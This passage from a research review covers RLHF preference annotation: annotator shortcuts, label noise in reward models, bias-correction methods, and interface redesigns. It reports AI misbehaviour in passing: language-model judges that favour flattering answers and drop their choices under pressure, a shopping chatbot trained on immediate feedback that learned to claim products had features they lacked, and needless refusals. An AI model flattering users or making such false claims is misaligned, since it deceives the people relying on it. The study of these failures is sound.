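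Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

People in the experiment may still have had a preference when they chose. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason they gave matched their original answer, even though they reported nothing wrong. Only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the swapped-in answer, and most of the rest were too vague to trace. The page also hid the other answer, which made the swap harder to spot. In ordinary annotation, the original choice would already be in the data.

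Wu's participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF annotators' labels on 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may reflect stable differences between people, but much of it could come from arbitrary choices.

Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the labels on a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs. The table shows the results for the smaller of two reward models (86 million parameters), whose accuracy Wu measured on pairs with unaltered labels.

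| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely moved at first because it depends only on which answer scores higher. If 90% of people prefer one answer, swapping 10% of the labels at random lowers the share of labels favouring it to 82%. The fitted difference in reward falls from 2.2 to 1.5 but still favours the same answer. When Wu had swapped about 16% of the labels, the average difference in reward between chosen and rejected answers had halved for the smaller model. For a larger model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 33%.

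Meanwhile, the smaller model relied more on length. With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about preferences and accuracy fell to chance. The scores bunched together, which explains the low correlation in the last row, but the rank correlation between length and reward reached 0.39. Unstable choices can therefore make a model rely more on a surface cue even if the annotators were not using it.

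Errors on close calls matter most. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward, the useful signal almost disappeared in both models. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Annotators are probably least certain about close calls, so random swaps may understate the damage their errors do. However, both models are small by current standards, and Wu notes that larger ones may tolerate more errors.

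### How much training still rests on human comparisons

Preference data is still a standard part of training, though it is now one among several. Manning's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, calls it the engine of the method and says it is hard to replace. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) notes that some developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

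Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers have released intermediate versions. They ran three tests on each model, and preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. They had also learned from far more example answers than preferences. Annotators' preference for agreement is therefore probably not the main source of flattery in these models, although the result does not cover length, formatting or other cues.

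Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human judgement remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Evaluation matters because developers and customers use public votes to compare models. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted French votes for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking.

Developers can have language models do the judging, but this does not remove the problem. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

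## Correcting reward models for annotators' shortcuts

A developer who suspects that annotators took shortcuts can still use their comparisons, either by modeling the suspect choices as less reliable or by changing how much each comparison counts in training. The developer can also redesign the task so that annotators rely less on shortcuts.

### Lowering β for suspect choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter et al., May 2026) replaces the usual fixed β with one that is lower for choices that probably reflect a cognitive bias.

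One example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. Most think it likelier that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller at all. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

For each comparison, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a bias. The program then sets

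$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k is how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these values, β falls abruptly, from 0.95 at an estimated D of 0.3 to 0.05 at an estimated D of 0.5.

D depends on both the question and the annotator's answer. Someone with statistical training who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps a high β, even though the problem often leads people to the wrong answer.

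Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and an answer that fits the bias. They then simulated biased annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model answered new questions correctly.

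| Training | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | about 41% | 42.4% |
| Biased labels, fixed β | 9% to 10% | about 1.7% |
| Biased labels, β adjusted for each choice | 49.2% | 67.6% |

Every fixed β tested, from 0.1 to 1, gave the same poor results, and so did random values. On the BRU test, which had only 21 questions, the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant. On TruthfulQA, an unrelated test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the model trained on CogBias scored 0.5 percentage points lower than the original, which was also not significant.

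The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For CogBias, the judge was a small language model, which identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. That accuracy required 20 annotated examples of each bias, which were used to find the biases on which the judge was consistently backwards and reverse its scores for them. On the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the method raised the trained model's accuracy by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. On the four where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

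### When a lower β reverses a bias

A single comparison that annotators make repeatedly shows why the judge matters so much. Suppose n<sub>u</sub> labels favour the unbiased answer, each with a β of β<sub>u</sub>, and n<sub>b</sub> labels favour the biased answer, each with a β of β<sub>b</sub>. Write d for the reward of the unbiased answer minus the reward of the biased one, and σ for the logistic function. Training looks for the d that maximises

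$$n_u \log \sigma(\beta_u d) + n_b \log \sigma(-\beta_b d)$$

At d = 0, the slope of this expression is half of n<sub>u</sub>β<sub>u</sub> − n<sub>b</sub>β<sub>b</sub>. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so the best d is positive exactly when

$$n_u\,\beta_u > n_b\,\beta_b$$

Three biased labels with a β of 0.1 each total 0.3, against 0.9 for the one unbiased label, so the unbiased answer wins by about 1.7 points. If every label had a β of 1, the biased answer would have won by 1.1 points.

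This condition probably explains why four of the biases hardly improved. A judge that guesses gives both answers the same β on average, so three labels for one answer outweigh one label for the other. The condition also fits another experiment by Horter and colleagues, in which β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. All the labels for a question then had the same β, and accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1.

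Lowering β equally for all the labels can make matters worse. If three labels favor one answer and one favors the other, the gap between the answers is 1.1 points when β is 1, but 11 points when β is 0.1. A low β means that annotators choose carelessly, so if they still pick one answer three times in four, that answer has to be much better. Training may stop long before the gap gets this large, because a low β also makes each training step smaller. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving β at 1 and multiplying each label's term in the sum by a weight. The condition for reversing the ranking would be the same, but equal weights would leave the gap at 1.1.

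If every annotator uses the shortcut, n<sub>u</sub> is zero and no positive β can reverse the ranking. The method works only if some annotators resist the bias, and the simulated data always included a minority who did. Even with five biased labels for each correct one, the trained model answered 53.5% of CogBias questions correctly.

The arithmetic is the same when the majority is right. Suppose three in four annotators choose a list because it is easier to use. If the judge treats a preference for lists as a bias and assigns the same values of 0.1 and 0.9, the reward model will learn that the plain answer is better.

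### Reweighting comparisons by their influence

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) uses a benchmark in place of a judge. Its method measures how each training comparison affects a reward model's reliance on length and formatting, then adjusts the comparison's weight accordingly.

The benchmark, RM-Bench, contains correct and incorrect answers, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer is more elaborate in Easy comparisons, the two answers match in style in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard ones. A reward model that favors elaborate answers will do well on Easy and badly on Hard. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on about 74,500 comparisons from a public dataset. It chose the correct answer in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard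 ones, which is worse than guessing.

To measure influence, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data well. For each training comparison j and each part of the benchmark, they calculated

$$\chi_j = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

Here φ is a copy's loss on that part of the benchmark, or how badly it predicts the correct answers. ℓ<sub>j</sub> is its loss on comparison j, and L is its average loss on all the training data. If the copies that fit comparison j unusually well also tend to do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and χ<sub>j</sub> is negative, so giving the comparison more weight should reduce the loss on Hard.

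The program then looks for the smallest changes in weight that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. The loss on Easy has to rise because a model that stops relying on style loses an advantage there. For the 5.3% of comparisons whose weights come out negative, the program swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, the researchers retrain the reward model with the new weights.

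| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets (Easy, Normal, Hard) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets (the same for five kinds of question) | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy. It fell slightly on Normal, where style doesn't indicate which response is better. The model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

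The correction also had a serious side effect that the average doesn't show. Some RM-Bench questions are harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and accuracy on the Easy versions of these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training comparisons in which annotators had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The program had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27 and swapped the labels on 27.3% of them. The longer answers were also more helpful to the user, so correcting for length removed evidence that people dislike needless refusals. When the researchers reset these weights to 1, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard was no smaller.

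Setting separate targets for five kinds of question almost eliminated this side effect, but the model did worse on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. The program also swapped 18.1% of the labels.

Measuring the influences took about 2,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. The three-target weights worked about as well for a smaller and a larger model from the same family, but raised accuracy on Hard by only 2.8 points in a model from another family. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the bias and to score the correction. RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent check either, because they consulted it when choosing their settings.

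Because this method can swap labels, it could in principle reverse a shortcut that every annotator shares, which lowering β cannot do. The reward model would then learn the opposite of what people chose, with the benchmark as the justification. An earlier method, from *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), also needs an outside standard, in this case a set of comparisons already designed to be free of bias. It was better than the alternatives at finding labels that researchers had altered to favour length or flattery.

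### Who decides what counts as bias

A correction for annotators' shortcuts cannot get its standard from the labels themselves. Horter and colleagues take theirs from psychologists' lists of biases and a language model's judgement. Wang and colleagues take theirs from RM-Bench, which specifies which answers are correct and that style should not matter. Both standards are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

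In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right to overrule annotators depends on their role. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be giving evidence about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

A company that hires annotators to apply its own style guide can overrule them whenever it disagrees. If annotators are giving evidence about a fact, the company needs better evidence to overrule them. It has better evidence for the Linda problem, because the rules of probability determine the answer. But if the company wants to know what the public likes, a widespread preference for lists is part of the answer. And if annotators have the authority to decide, their decision gives the company a reason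 to act on it even when it thinks they are wrong.

According to Coyne, annotators can have the authority to decide for the public only if they are a random or representative sample of it, and the company probably also has to agree. Many crowdworkers would not qualify. Even a representative annotator has hardly decided anything for the public if they pick the answer formatted as a list without reading the other one. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and treating each differently. For example, a developer might correct annotators' judgements of medical accuracy but leave their taste in tone alone.

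Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people said risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for questions with a provably correct answer, but a weaker one for most comparisons of a chatbot's answers, where no such research has established which answer a clear-headed person would choose. The method also assumes that people have a true preference distinct from the biased one they express, which Infante and colleagues dispute.

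### Language models expect people to be rational

A judge that looks for biased choices needs a reasonable idea of how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models have one by asking five of them to predict the choices people had made in 9,831 problems. Each problem offered two gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10.

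When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions matched neither people nor the rule well. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people did.

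In a second task, the models were given the group of sweets someone had chosen and judged how strongly the choice showed that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.95 with those of a model that assumes the Boltzmann formula and at 0.97 with those of people, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

These results are only limited evidence against Horter and colleagues' method. Their judge just has to identify which answer is more biased, and a model with a strong sense of the rational answer may do that well. On BRU, a more recent model was right 98% of the time. With ordinary annotation, the judge would also have to infer why someone preferred an answer. A judge that assumes people are rational may infer that an annotator who always picks lists values lists, which is the mistake it was supposed to correct. Asking people to check the judge might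 not help, since they make the same assumption.

The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better, but among those tested, the more capable models generally made more rational predictions. Wu found that language models give up their own judgements easily, which is another reason not to rely on one as the only judge.

### Changing the task

Several teams have tried changing what annotators see or how they choose, and most of them tested the changes on real people.

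In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes they do, whereas most researchers adjust the model. Participants learned how a vehicle earns points on a grid and then compared pairs of short routes. Under one model, people prefer the route that collects more points. Under another, they prefer the route with better decisions, whose benefits may come only later.

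Training people to use one of these rules, with ten people in each group, clearly moved their choices towards it. When participants had to apply the rule to a new game, only training in counting points still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that the other rule was too tiring. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small but significant effect. But in a game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one rule significantly moved people towards a different one.

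Teaching annotators a known rule would solve part of the problem with heuristics, because the program would no longer have to infer how people choose. But the rule can still omit some of what annotators value. People trained to count points made choices that fitted the model better, yet the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers could detect this because they had set the rewards themselves, which nobody can do for an annotator's own values.

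Clearer instructions can also make annotators agree more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that revised instructions raised unanimous agreement from 61% to 75% when experts judged whether an answer was correct. But agreement is a poor test for shortcuts, because annotators who all picked the longer answer would agree perfectly.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces an interface that splits the two long answers being compared into single claims, links similar claims and fades the less relevant ones. In a study with 160 crowdworkers, people chose the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with this interface and 61.6% with the usual one, but took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain in accuracy was larger, at 6.4 points, when people were not fully certain.

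Shi and colleagues count an answer as correct if earlier annotators chose it in HH-RLHF, so their study measures agreement with other people's quick judgements. They also left out pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the study provides little evidence about length as a shortcut. Splitting answers into claims should make it harder for annotators to choose by layout, but the researchers note that the interface does not suit judgements of tone, style or coherence.

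Some shortcuts come from judging too early. A shopper may like a chatbot's confident recommendation and regret the purchase later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. They trained a shopping chatbot using a language model as the evaluator. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated outcomes, both satisfaction and real value rose. They also report that real users got better results and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained this way. The approach works only where an answer leads to a decision whose outcome someone can simulate.

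Annotators with AI assistance can take a new shortcut by accepting whatever the AI suggests. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing AI suggestions, recommends designing tasks so that people have no incentive to take shortcuts. It adds that no incentive can make people perform beyond their abilities.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared ten kinds of assistance for people fact-checking 1,918 AI-written sentences. An AI checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted people was right 80.6% of the time. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Leaving those sentences to unassisted people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied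 on the AI too much.

The best display changed as people gained experience. After practice, people no longer benefited from the search results and quotations, and the displays that pushed them hardest towards the AI's answer made them less accurate than they were with no assistance.
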